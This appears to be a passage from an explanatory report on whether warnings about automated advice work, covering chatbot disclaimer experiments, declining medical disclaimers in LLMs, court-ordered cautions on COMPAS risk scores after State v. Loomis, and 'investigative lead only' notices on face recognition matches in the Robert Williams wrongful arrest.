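Neither the wording nor the timing of the warnings explains the mixed results. General messages reduced bias in Vicente and Matute's second experiment but had no detectable effect in the trials by Kıyak and by Spearing. In Spearing's trial, neither a short notice after the article nor a long passage before it significantly reduced the article's influence.

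Putting the notice inside the answer looks more promising. The LSAT disclaimer and the tutor's reminders both came at the end of the advice, where a reader would reach them just before deciding what to do. But placement can't be enough on its own, because Kıyak and colleagues also displayed their notice prominently with the advice.

Differences in how easily people could check for mistakes fit the results best. People could inspect the tissue samples and reread the LSAT questions, and the database students could question the tutor further or consult their lecture slides. Checking was harder in the other experiments, where the medical students' cases were deliberately ambiguous, many of the beans in the jars were hidden, and most readers of the economics article probably lacked the knowledge to refute it. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because none of these experiments gave one group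 a way to check and withheld it from another.

More specific warnings could make checking easier by showing people where to look. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and others in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three types of task. To write such a description, the developer must first find the weak points.

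### Why a constant notice can't identify errors

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence, shows what a notice on every answer can't do. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong. The probability that an answer is wrong, given that it carries the notice, is:

P(wrong | notice) = P(notice | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ P(notice) = 1 × 0.10 ÷ 1 = 10%

The notice is certain to appear whether the answer is right or wrong, so seeing it leaves the risk where it was. Now suppose that the developer replaces it with a flag that appears on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones:

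P(wrong | flag) = (0.60 × 0.10) ÷ (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.06 ÷ 0.15 = 40%

The same figures are easier to follow as counts of 1,000 answers:

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 | 4.7% |
| All answers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A user with time to check 150 answers would find about 15 errors by picking answers at random and about 60 by checking flagged ones. The flag is useful even though most flagged answers are right, because it is six times as likely to appear on a wrong answer as on a right one. A constant notice is equally likely to appear on both, so it doesn't help the user choose which answers to check. The same is true of any warning with fixed text, including those a US court has ordered for criminal risk scores.

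A warning that appears only sometimes is better than a standing notice only if it appears more often beside errors. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) tested two LLMs on ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer was almost uncorrelated with the share that were potentially harmful. With only ten cases, the test could have missed a moderate relationship, but a patient couldn't have relied on the disclaimer to identify potentially harmful advice.

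A constant notice can still be useful under Bayes' rule. Someone who believes that a chatbot is never wrong starts from the wrong error rate, and a notice may correct that belief. It may also prompt people to check answers, as the randomly placed hedges on medical answers seem to have done. Such checking could explain how a fixed disclaimer helped people tell good LSAT advice from bad, if that result was real.

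### When the unmarked answer looks verified

Flags can make users too confident in unflagged answers. In the example, 40 of the 100 wrong answers carry no flag. The error rate among unflagged answers is less than half the average, so a user can reasonably worry less about them, but it would be a mistake to treat them as verified.

Whether this does harm depends on how much checking people give up. Suppose users would have caught 30 of the 100 errors through their own spot checks. If they now check only flagged answers, they catch 60. But if the flag marked only 20% of wrong answers, they would catch 20, which is fewer than they would have caught without the flag.

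Kim, Liao and colleagues tested how people respond to hedged medical answers. Participants agreed with unhedged answers slightly more often when the other half of the answers began with "It's not clear" than when no answers had hedges. The difference may be due to chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if people took a missing hedge as reassurance.

Labels that identify content as AI-generated raise a different problem, because people may take a description of where a text came from as a judgement on whether it is true. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated less accurate than the same headlines labelled as human-written, whether or not the headlines were true. Such a label protects readers from some false headlines but also makes them doubt true ones.

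General warnings about misinformation can also lead people to classify true information as false, according to earlier research by Guess and others cited in *Echoes of Doubt*. Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods* gives a more favourable summary, reporting that brief explanations and reminders about AI errors lower the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, but that figure doesn't measure how much credibility true statements lose.

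### The decline of medical disclaimers

Medical disclaimers became less common in chatbots' answers while researchers were testing notices. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 patient questions to 17 LLMs released between 2022 and 2025, asking each three times. They counted explicit statements that the system wasn't a medical professional or qualified to give medical advice. The table groups the results by model release year.

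| Release year | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The trend is clear, but the yearly averages depend heavily on which models the researchers included. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of answers, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 2.5%. Two of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never included one.

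Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, and a simple average across the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

Even when disclaimers were common, they didn't necessarily appear where a mistake would be most dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo put one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. But with images, the models included disclaimers more often for high-risk findings, such as mammograms that suggested cancer.

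The share of answers with a disclaimer also depends on what counts as one. Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to consult a doctor, because it doesn't state the system's limitations. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) used a broader definition and found a disclaimer or referral in 99% of answers. By the older rules for warning design, a referral such as "See a doctor today about this chest pain" may be more useful than a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor", because it gives the reader something to do.

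The decline may not have continued, either. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer systems on low back pain and found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one every time. But when the questions included images, only 28% of answers had disclaimers, and those two systems gave none. These figures cover only one medical condition and may use a different definition of a disclaimer, so they can't extend the table.

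Sharma and colleagues also accessed the models through programming interfaces, not the apps that patients use. A chat app may still show its standing notice when an answer has no disclaimer. Patients then no longer see a warning about their medical question, only a general one that would apply to any topic.

The researchers recommend including a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapting it to the seriousness of the case. Their study measured what the models wrote, but not what patients did with it. Generic notices had weak effects in experiments, so the loss of "I am not a doctor" may have changed patients' behaviour less than the percentages suggest. Adapting the warning to the case is the more promising part of the recommendation, because the warning would at least vary with the risk.

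### Repetition and training

People may also stop noticing a warning they see every day. Bo, Wan and Anderson raise this possibility, known as alarm fatigue, and suggest that disclaimers may work best for new users or in short interactions. None of the experiments described here measured alarm fatigue. Bo, Wan and Anderson's participants saw advice on four questions, Kıyak's students saw it on three cases, and Spearing's readers saw a single article, whereas a regular chatbot user may see the same notice thousands of times.

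Ignoring the notice would be partly reasonable, since it is a false alarm whenever the answer is right. As systems improve, checking will turn up errors even less often, so people will have less reason to check. As possible remedies, Bo, Wan and Anderson mention varying the wording within the conversation and showing the disclaimer only when errors are particularly likely. The second remedy would make the notice a warning about particular answers, and it would require a way to predict errors.

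Training gives people far more information than a notice can, but AI errors can still mislead them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. The researchers randomly assigned them to either error-free suggestions or ones containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. Physicians offered the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

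All of these physicians knew far more about AI's weaknesses than a one-line notice could teach them. They also had medical knowledge, while Spearing's readers lacked knowledge of economics. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show that it was useless. Some of the gap may come from good suggestions helping the first group, since that group received correct advice instead of working alone.

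### The case for keeping the notice

The weak evidence for notices isn't a good reason to remove them. They are easy to display, and the LSAT disclaimer added little to the time people spent on the advice. It made people rate the advice as less helpful, but there was no sign that they followed less of the right advice on those questions. A measure with such small drawbacks can be worthwhile even if it prevents only a few errors.

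Honesty is a separate reason to keep the notice. An organisation that knows its chatbot makes mistakes should say so, whether or not this changes anyone's behaviour. Removing the notice because users ignore it would also leave new users without a warning. Some of them may assume, as some GOV.UK Chat users did, that the chatbot's answers can't be wrong.

The notice is inadequate as an organisation's main protection against errors because it leaves users to check the answers without making checking easier. Many of the students who used the database tutor wanted reliable answers or easier ways to check them, such as references to the course material. One wanted a guarantee that the tutor would be responsible for any mistakes.

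A more informative notice could include a measured error rate. "Can make mistakes" is true of every source, so it gives a new user little idea of how careful to be. "About 1 in 10 answers is wrong or incomplete" would be nearly as short. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, emphasising a 20% error rate made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The Government Digital Service already has such a figure for GOV.UK Chat.

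## Warnings ordered by a court: risk scores after State v. Loomis

In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ordered a warning for sentencing judges about COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants are to commit further crimes. The court specified which weaknesses the warning had to mention, so it is far more detailed than "AI can make mistakes", and researchers later tested its wording. But like a chatbot's standing notice, the warning is the same whether the score is accurate or misleading.

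### How a score reaches the judge

The company Northpointe designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help prison and probation staff place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. According to the court's opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the software uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce a chart with three bars. The bars show, on a scale from one to ten, the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of reoffending violently.

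The scores compare a defendant with people who have similar histories, so a defendant can score high on the violence bar without ever having been violent. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision will score medium or high on that bar even without a violent offence.

Judges see the chart attached to a pre-sentence investigation report, an official account of the offender that helps them choose a sentence. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections says its probation and parole agents carry out investigations for the courts. A private company's calculation therefore appears in a state document, beside facts that officials gathered.

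Placing the score in a presentence report is an authority cue, because it suggests that the score is as well founded as the rest of the report. The COMPAS printout in Eric Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers, including one that put his previous arrests at 12. Loomis could check and correct those answers, but nobody in the courtroom could check how the software turned them into three bars, because Northpointe treated the method as a trade secret.

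### The sentence and the ruling

Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. All three bars in his risk assessment showed high risk.

Loomis's report already contained a warning to the judge that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as a factor in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

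A specific warning in the same document therefore didn't stop the judge from citing the score in his reasons. It is harder to establish whether the score changed the sentence, because the judge later said he would have imposed the same one without it, and Loomis's record gave him other grounds.

Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because its method was secret, it described groups instead of individuals and it took gender into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments but restricted the score's use. Judges may consider it when:

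- diverting low-risk offenders from prison to an alternative;
- assessing whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community;
- setting the conditions of probation and supervision, and responding to violations.

Judges may not use a risk score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider it when judging whether the offender could be supervised safely in the community, but it may not be the deciding factor. These rules are difficult to apply together, because a judge who finds that an offender can't live safely in the community will usually choose prison.

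The court also required judges to explain which factors other than the score independently support the sentence. This is closer to a structural control than the warning is, because it adds a step to the judge's work. But judges can write those reasons after seeing the score, so the requirement doesn't ensure that they would have reached the same sentence without the score.

### Five cautions without a correction

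Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must now list the limits on the score's use. The court said the written notice should also contain five cautions. The second column of the table shows what a judge could infer from each caution about a defendant with a high score.

| Caution required by the court | What it implies for a high score |
|---|---|
| The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores | The judge can't check the calculation, but the true risk could be higher or lower |
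| Scores rest on group data and identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual | This defendant may differ from the group in either direction |
| Some studies question whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk | The score may be too high for a minority defendant, by an unstated amount |
| The software uses a national sample, no study has validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring and updating | The score may fit Wisconsin badly, in either direction |
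| The developer intended the software for corrections staff, not for sentencing | The score may answer a different question from the judge's |

Only the third caution indicates which way the score might be wrong, and none indicates how much to discount it. A judge who takes all five seriously could reasonably treat an eight as a seven or a four, or ignore it. In a law review article, Freeman criticises the court for offering "only a series of warning labels" to keep judges from relying too heavily on the score.

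The court had seen information that could have made its warning more useful. The corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases, which at least suggests how often to override one. A 2010 study in California found that the general reoffending scale met a conventional standard for predictive accuracy but the violence scale didn't. Based on that study, the court could have warned judges to give the violence bar less weight than the general one.

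ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white ones, an analysis Northpointe disputed. In *Code is law*, Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024) later used the same data to argue that the predictions favour jailing over release. If they are right, judges should know that the scores lean towards detention, but the 2016 list of warnings doesn't mention this.

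Part of the fourth caution may have been out of date from the start. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016) took effect in January, almost six months before the ruling. Norming sets the group that the software compares a defendant with. Suppose each point on the scale represents a tenth of that group. A defendant whose answers look riskier than those of 75% of offenders nationally, but only 55% of those in Wisconsin, would score eight by national norms and six by the state's. The caution about the missing validation study could still have been correct, because validation is a separate process that checks whether people with higher scores reoffend more often.

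The court expected such changes and said that officials should update the notice regularly. Detailed warnings need these updates to stay accurate, unlike general ones like "AI can make mistakes."

### Testing the warning on 878 people

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the court's warnings on 878 people in the United States, chosen for having served on juries or had other jury experience, not as lawyers or judges. The study used fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. In the main version, participants decided whether to grant bail before they saw the machine's prediction.

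The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend. They didn't change bail decisions or make participants better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. The researchers also varied the experiment, and Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* summarises the results.

| Variation | Result |
|---|---|
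| Warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Added information about the predictions' low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| No decision before seeing the prediction | The warnings still didn't affect bail decisions |
| More defendants who had committed violent crimes | No change |
| Feedback on outcomes and payment for accuracy | A small, weakly significant effect |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, and did so when it was closer to the truth |

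A warning can lower someone's estimate of risk without changing a yes-or-no decision. A person who refuses bail whenever the risk of reoffending seems higher than 50% will still refuse if a warning lowers their estimate from 70% to 62%. The same reduction could matter more in sentencing, where a judge chooses a number of months instead of deciding yes or no. The bail results may therefore understate the warning's effect on sentencing, the use for which the court wrote it.

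The result for accuracy figures weakens the case for simply putting an error rate in a notice. An error rate did help in Vicente and Matute's experiment, but participants could check the tissue images themselves. Nobody can check what a defendant will do over the next two years, so a person who learns that the prediction is often wrong still has little to replace it with.

The warnings clearly changed what people did only in the last variation, and the change was harmful because participants became warier of the advice in the wrong cases. That version of the task was also unusual because it combined graphical warnings with feedback and payment. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback on whether they were right.

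An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers suggests another reason for the weak effects. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) also used fifty cases and had people predict reoffending before and after seeing a machine's prediction. The researchers told participants that the machine was right for 68% of defendants. The advice had only a small effect, mostly towards predicting that a defendant would not reoffend. People followed it more when they were paid to follow it, but not when they were given feedback or paid for accuracy.

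If people in the later experiment also rely little on the score, a warning can't reduce their reliance much. Kıyak and colleagues faced the same problem, because the medical students in their study rejected most of ChatGPT's advice. A warning that doesn't change decisions under these conditions might still influence a judge who defers heavily to the score.

### The warning below the number

Another experiment placed some of the court's wording directly below a COMPAS score. In it, 225 online workers in the United States read profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, which gave each defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal record. The workers were split equally into three groups. One saw only the profiles, another also saw the scores, and the third saw the profiles and scores with the caution about minority offenders. Everyone rated each defendant's risk and predicted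 whether they would commit another crime within two years. Participants earned a bonus if they were right more than 65% of the time.

| | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and score | 51.0% |
| Profile, score and caution | 53.5% |
| COMPAS alone | 65.0% |

The differences between the three groups could all be due to chance. The caution therefore didn't measurably improve accuracy, although the experiment can't rule out a small benefit. When the researchers asked participants how they had taken the scores into account, nobody mentioned the caution. The experiment tested only part of the court's warning, because participants saw one of its five cautions.

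In a second experiment with the same 40 defendants, the researchers tested whether people anchored on the score, meaning they started from the number and adjusted too little. They lowered the real score by three points for one group and raised it by three for the other, keeping it between zero and ten. For a defendant with a real score of five, one group saw a two and the other saw an eight.

The group that saw low scores gave an average rating of 3.88, and the group that saw high scores gave 5.96. The low and high versions of a score were at most six points apart. The researchers calculated how much of that gap the ratings moved for each defendant, and the average was 57%. These participants saw no warning, so the result doesn't establish whether one would have reduced the anchoring. It does suggest why a warning might fail. A reader who learns that a score of eight is uncertain still has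 to start from some number, and the eight they have already seen is the most obvious choice.

Evidence suggests that judges anchor too. In a 2006 experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, judges rolled loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave an average sentence of five months, and those who rolled a high number gave eight. The judges presumably knew without a warning that dice are a poor guide to sentencing. The judge in Loomis's case may have been right that the score made no difference to the sentence, but this experiment is a reason to be cautious about his own account of what influenced him.

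### What the warning preserves

Even if the warning doesn't change decisions, it may help defendants challenge them. Loomis hired an expert to explain the score's limits, but a defence lawyer can now quote an official document instead. If a judge cites the score, an appeal court can compare the judge's reasons with the uses the notice permits. The notice also records what officials knew about the software's weaknesses at the time.

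Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, would have gone further and required judges to evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case. That would have given appeals courts more to review than a standard notice that a judge may not have read. It would also have been demanding, since the Supreme Court justices had struggled to understand COMPAS. At the hearing they repeatedly asked how it worked and got few answers, and they had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief explaining it.

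The law professor Danielle Citron (2016), in *At Forbes*, accepted that Loomis and his lawyers had notice of the score but objected that this didn't let them contest it, because they couldn't examine the method behind it. The defence learns from the court's warning that the method is secret but still can't examine it. According to EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), Citron also cautioned that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. Similarly, the students in Skitka's flight simulator followed an aid whose accuracy they underestimated.

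Loomis's own appeal shows that a warning may give a defendant little ground to challenge a sentence. The judge had never seen the five cautions, but the Supreme Court upheld the sentence because he said he would have imposed the same one without the score. The court also concluded that he knew of two of the limits because the report contained them. If courts treat a warning's presence as proof that the judge heeded it, the warning can make a sentence harder to overturn. The consumer group Which? expected the warnings in GOV.UK's app to have a similar effect on taxpayers who act on a chatbot's mistake.

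Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling by saying that judges could consider the score but could not rely on it for the sentence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) finds this part of the ruling contradictory, because the court defended the score's use on the grounds that it had made no discernible difference to Loomis's sentence, while also expecting such tools to improve sentencing. A score can't improve a sentence without influencing it, and the warning doesn't tell judges how much influence is acceptable.

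The ruling also gave the software a new source of authority. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a post by the vendor, equivant, has the headline "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The text beneath it quotes the court's condition that judges observe the limitations and cautions, but someone who read only the headline would miss that condition.

### From jurors to judges

None of these experiments tested the court's warning on judges deciding real cases. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) notes that lay participants make predictions instead of decisions, but argues that such studies can still reveal general patterns in how people work with algorithms. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose lay people partly because judges differ in their experience of risk scores and in their local attitudes to jail. Random assignment would also balance these differences if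 enough judges took part, which weakens this reason for using lay people.

Judges could respond to the warning more or less strongly than lay people. They know more about crime and sentencing, so the warning may lead them to rely more on that knowledge. But they also see the same warning in case after case and may stop reading it. An elected judge may also fear releasing someone with a high score who then commits a serious crime, and a warning about the score's accuracy does not reduce that fear.

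Most research on judges has examined how they use scores, not how they respond to warnings. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite a study by Garrett and Monahan that found judges differ markedly in how they use risk assessments. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) concerns judges' resistance to such a tool. Where judges already disregard the score, there is little overreliance for a warning to prevent. A field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, evaluated a different score, the Public Safety Assessment, which judges there use when deciding whether to release people before trial. Randomly varying the notice attached to a score in a similar setting would test the 2016 ruling much better than another online survey would.

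The Wisconsin Department of Corrections still uses COMPAS from intake onwards to assess the risk of reoffending and plan programmes and supervision, according to a department report for the 2025 fiscal year. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) still quotes the 2016 cautions in its account of the case law, including the one about the missing Wisconsin validation study. Neither source establishes whether the notices that judges now receive reflect current evidence, as the court asked.

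## Face recognition matches marked as leads only

Police use face recognition software to find possible names for unknown people in photographs and video. The results often come with a notice that a match is only an investigative lead, not grounds for an arrest. This notice is firmer than the cautions Wisconsin judges receive about risk scores, because it rules out a specific use of the result. Even so, police have arrested people based on little more than a match. In 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit over one such arrest by changing what its officers must do after a match before making an arrest.

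### What the investigator receives

An investigator submits a probe image, a picture of the unknown person, often from a security camera. The software compares the face with those in a database and typically lists the closest candidates, each with a similarity score. The score measures the computed similarity of two photographs, not the probability that they show the same person, so an "85 percent match" doesn't mean a 15 percent chance of error.

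In Michigan, an examiner reduces the list to one name before the detective sees it. Jennifer Coulson, who does this work for the Michigan State Police, described the process in *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). A search of the state's driver's licence photographs and mugshots returns either 243 candidates or none, and a search of an FBI database returns 50 or none. Coulson compares the eyes, nose, mouth and ears with those in the probe image. She typically looks at about 25 candidates if the image is clear and up to 150 if it is poor.

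Anyone looking at a list of 243 faces can tell that nearly all of them belong to the wrong person, but a single name on an official form doesn't make it obvious that the match could be wrong. The form in the Detroit case had no similarity score and no other candidates, as the City of Detroit admits in its *Defendants' Answer to Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2023), and the police didn't ask for either.

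### Why the best match can be a stranger

Suppose one person in 500,000 looks convincingly like the thief in a blurry picture. If detectives already suspect a man because of his fingerprints, and he also looks like the thief, the likeness is strong evidence, because an innocent suspect would be very unlikely to look like the thief. But a database of eight million people contains about 16 innocent people who look that similar, and the software is designed to find them. If the thief is in the database too, he is one of about 17 good candidates, and if he isn't, even the closest match is innocent.

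An examiner's review doesn't remove this problem, because the wrong candidates also look right to people. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera wrote *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (2023) for the plaintiff's lawyers in the Detroit case. The report cites an experiment in which participants compared a person standing in front of them with ten photographs. When none of the photographs showed that person, 37.8% of participants still picked one. Trained examiners may do better, but they often work from worse images.

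### The arrest of Robert Williams

On 2 October 2018, someone stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed by the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, and other lawyers, states that the security camera recorded the thief from above and at a distance, with a baseball cap shading his face. The city denied much of this description, but the complaint quotes the police chief at the time calling the picture "blurry".

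In March 2019 a detective sent a still from the video for a search, and the state police replied with a report naming Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a Detroit suburb. The notice on the report began "THIS DOCUMENT IS NOT A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION". It said that the lead was not probable cause, the reasonable grounds US law requires for an arrest, and that police needed to investigate further. The words "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD ONLY" were in red. The notice was a good warning by the rules of warning design, because it stood out, named the mistake to avoid and gave an instruction.

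The photograph of Williams came from an expired driver's licence. The complaint says the state also had a newer photograph of him, which the search had not returned as a likely match. That omission was a reason to doubt the lead.

Detective Donald Bussa, who took over the case in May, tried to show shop employees a photo line-up, which mixes a suspect's picture with pictures of innocent people, known as fillers. When that failed, he turned to Katherine Johnston, a theft-prevention contractor for Shinola. According to Kovera, Johnston had watched the security video but had not witnessed the theft. She knew that face recognition had produced a suspect, and she had a still from the video in front of her while she looked at the six photographs. She chose Williams after seven minutes.

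Bussa requested an arrest warrant the same day. According to the complaint, he wrote that face recognition "came back with a hit" and left out that Johnston was not an eyewitness. A sergeant from the timekeeping office approved the request, and then a prosecutor and a magistrate did too. These approvals added little protection, because people who review a detective's summary can't easily notice what it omits.

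Police arrested Williams outside his home on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. His lawyers said he was driving home from work at the time of the theft. The prosecutor dropped the case, and the city attorney later acknowledged police misconduct (Michigan Public, 2021).

Bussa arguably followed the notice's call for further investigation by arranging a line-up. But the notice didn't explain which kinds of investigation would count.

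### A line-up that repeats the match

A line-up works best when police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to his face. If he is innocent, he will probably look no more like the offender than the fillers do, so a witness has little reason to pick him. Face recognition removes this safeguard because it selects people for their resemblance to the offender. An innocent person it selects may well look more like the offender than anyone else in the line-up.

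The usual way of choosing fillers makes this worse. As the ACLU argued in a Florida lawsuit quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), police choose fillers who resemble the suspect rather than the offender. The suspect is therefore likely to look more like the offender than the fillers do.

A hypothetical example shows how much this weakens line-up evidence. Suppose police put 100 suspects in line-ups, 40 of them guilty, and witnesses pick 60% of the guilty ones. Witnesses also pick 40% of the innocent suspects if software chose them as look-alikes, but only 5% if police found them by other means.

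| | Suspects found by other means | Suspects found by face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects picked, of 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Innocent suspects picked, of 60 | 3 | 24 |
| Share of picked suspects who are guilty | 89% | 50% |

Being picked raises the probability of guilt from 40% to 89% in the first column but only to 50% in the second. But the two identifications look the same to a detective or a magistrate.

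Johnston's choice was even weaker, because she had no memory of the thief. She compared Williams's face with the same footage the software had used, so police counted one source of evidence twice. Knowing about the match probably also made her more likely to choose someone. Kovera cites an experiment with line-ups that didn't include the culprit. When the instructions implied he was there, 78% of witnesses picked an innocent person, compared with 33% after neutral instructions.

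### Departments that treated a match as enough

Other police departments have relied on matches as heavily as Detroit did. The Washington Post's investigation *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people on a face recognition match without other evidence. Fortune (2025) reports that these arrests went against local standards, and that in most cases officers failed to gather basic information such as alibis. The newspaper had reviewed 23 departments, according to Best of AI's summary, also titled *Arrested by AI* (2025), and police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match" in one report.

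Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* (2025) notes that police had relied on problematic witness statements in six of the eight wrongful arrests the Post identified. This fits the argument about line-ups, though witness statements can be unreliable for many other reasons.

Most departments don't have to disclose when they use the technology, so the eight cases are "probably a small sample of the problem", as quoted in Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025). For the same reason, 15 out of 23 is not a national rate. An arrest made without other evidence can still be of the right person, so nobody can calculate how often the practice goes wrong without a count of the correct arrests that police made in the same way.

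### Detroit's new steps

The settlement is a structural control, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) sets it out in full. Detroit didn't admit liability, but it accepted rules that would have blocked Williams's arrest at several points. It also paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The left column follows his lawyers' and expert's account.

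| The Williams investigation | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Police searched for a shoplifter | Police may search only in cases of specified violent crimes or first-degree home invasion |
| The lead was an old photograph, and a newer one had not matched | The report must give the photograph's date and list the dates of any others of the same person in the database |
| A match alone put Williams in a line-up | A supervisor must first confirm that independent, reliable evidence points to the suspect |
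| The viewer had seen only the video and knew about the match | Only someone who saw the offender in person may view a line-up, and officers may not mention the match |
| The lead detective stayed in the room | An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time |
| A match and a line-up led to a warrant | Police need further independent, reliable evidence and written approval from two commanders |

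The notice remains and now explains that poor lighting and awkward angles cause errors, and that any result is false if the offender isn't in the database. Even an officer who skips the notice can't properly request a warrant without other evidence. Police must also attach the lead report to the request, so prosecutors can read the cautions.

Some of the rules were older than the settlement. Detroit had stopped using face recognition for non-violent thefts in September 2019, according to the complaint, but police arrested Williams more than three months later on the existing warrant. In *It didn't make sense at all* (Michigan Public, 2024), the department said it had introduced three independent sign-offs after his case. Police still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in 2023 for a carjacking she hadn't committed. In her lawsuit, the ACLU (2024) argued that an identification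 based solely on a face recognition result is inherently suggestive, but the judge ruled for the detective without a trial (*Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025).

Sign-offs on the quality of a match don't solve the main problem, because a match to an innocent look-alike can pass all of them. The settlement's more important change is that a match can't be the only basis for a line-up.

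Its weak point is that supervisors have to judge what counts as "independent". The approval form includes boxes for "Witness Statements" and "Other", and a detective already convinced by a match could tick one on weak evidence. Eurasia Review's opinion article *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* suggests a useful test: set the match aside and ask what reliable evidence still connects the person to the offence. In Williams's case, there would have been none.

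Detroit also agreed to train detectives in how searches work and why they fail. The training covers studies that found lower accuracy for people with darker skin. The three people publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested in Detroit after face recognition searches were all Black, according to the ACLU of Michigan. The most accurate algorithms now show very small differences between groups in US government tests, Biometric Update reports, but better software would still return look-alikes.

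Finally, the department had 180 days to audit arrests and warrants that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. If it found no independent evidence, it had to notify the prosecutor. The audit could help people who never contested their cases. One of Williams's lawyers told Fortune (2024) that defendants facing a match and a line-up result often feel significant pressure to plead guilty.

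### Arrests elsewhere in 2025 and 2026

Other police forces have kept making the mistakes that Detroit's rules address. By June 2026 the ACLU had counted at least 15 people arrested since 2019 because of false matches. One was Jalil Richardson, whom software flagged as an "85 percent match" for a man selling a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he was at work. The magazine Reason could identify only one other investigative step, a photo line-up shown to the witness and his brother. Richardson spent 86 days in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

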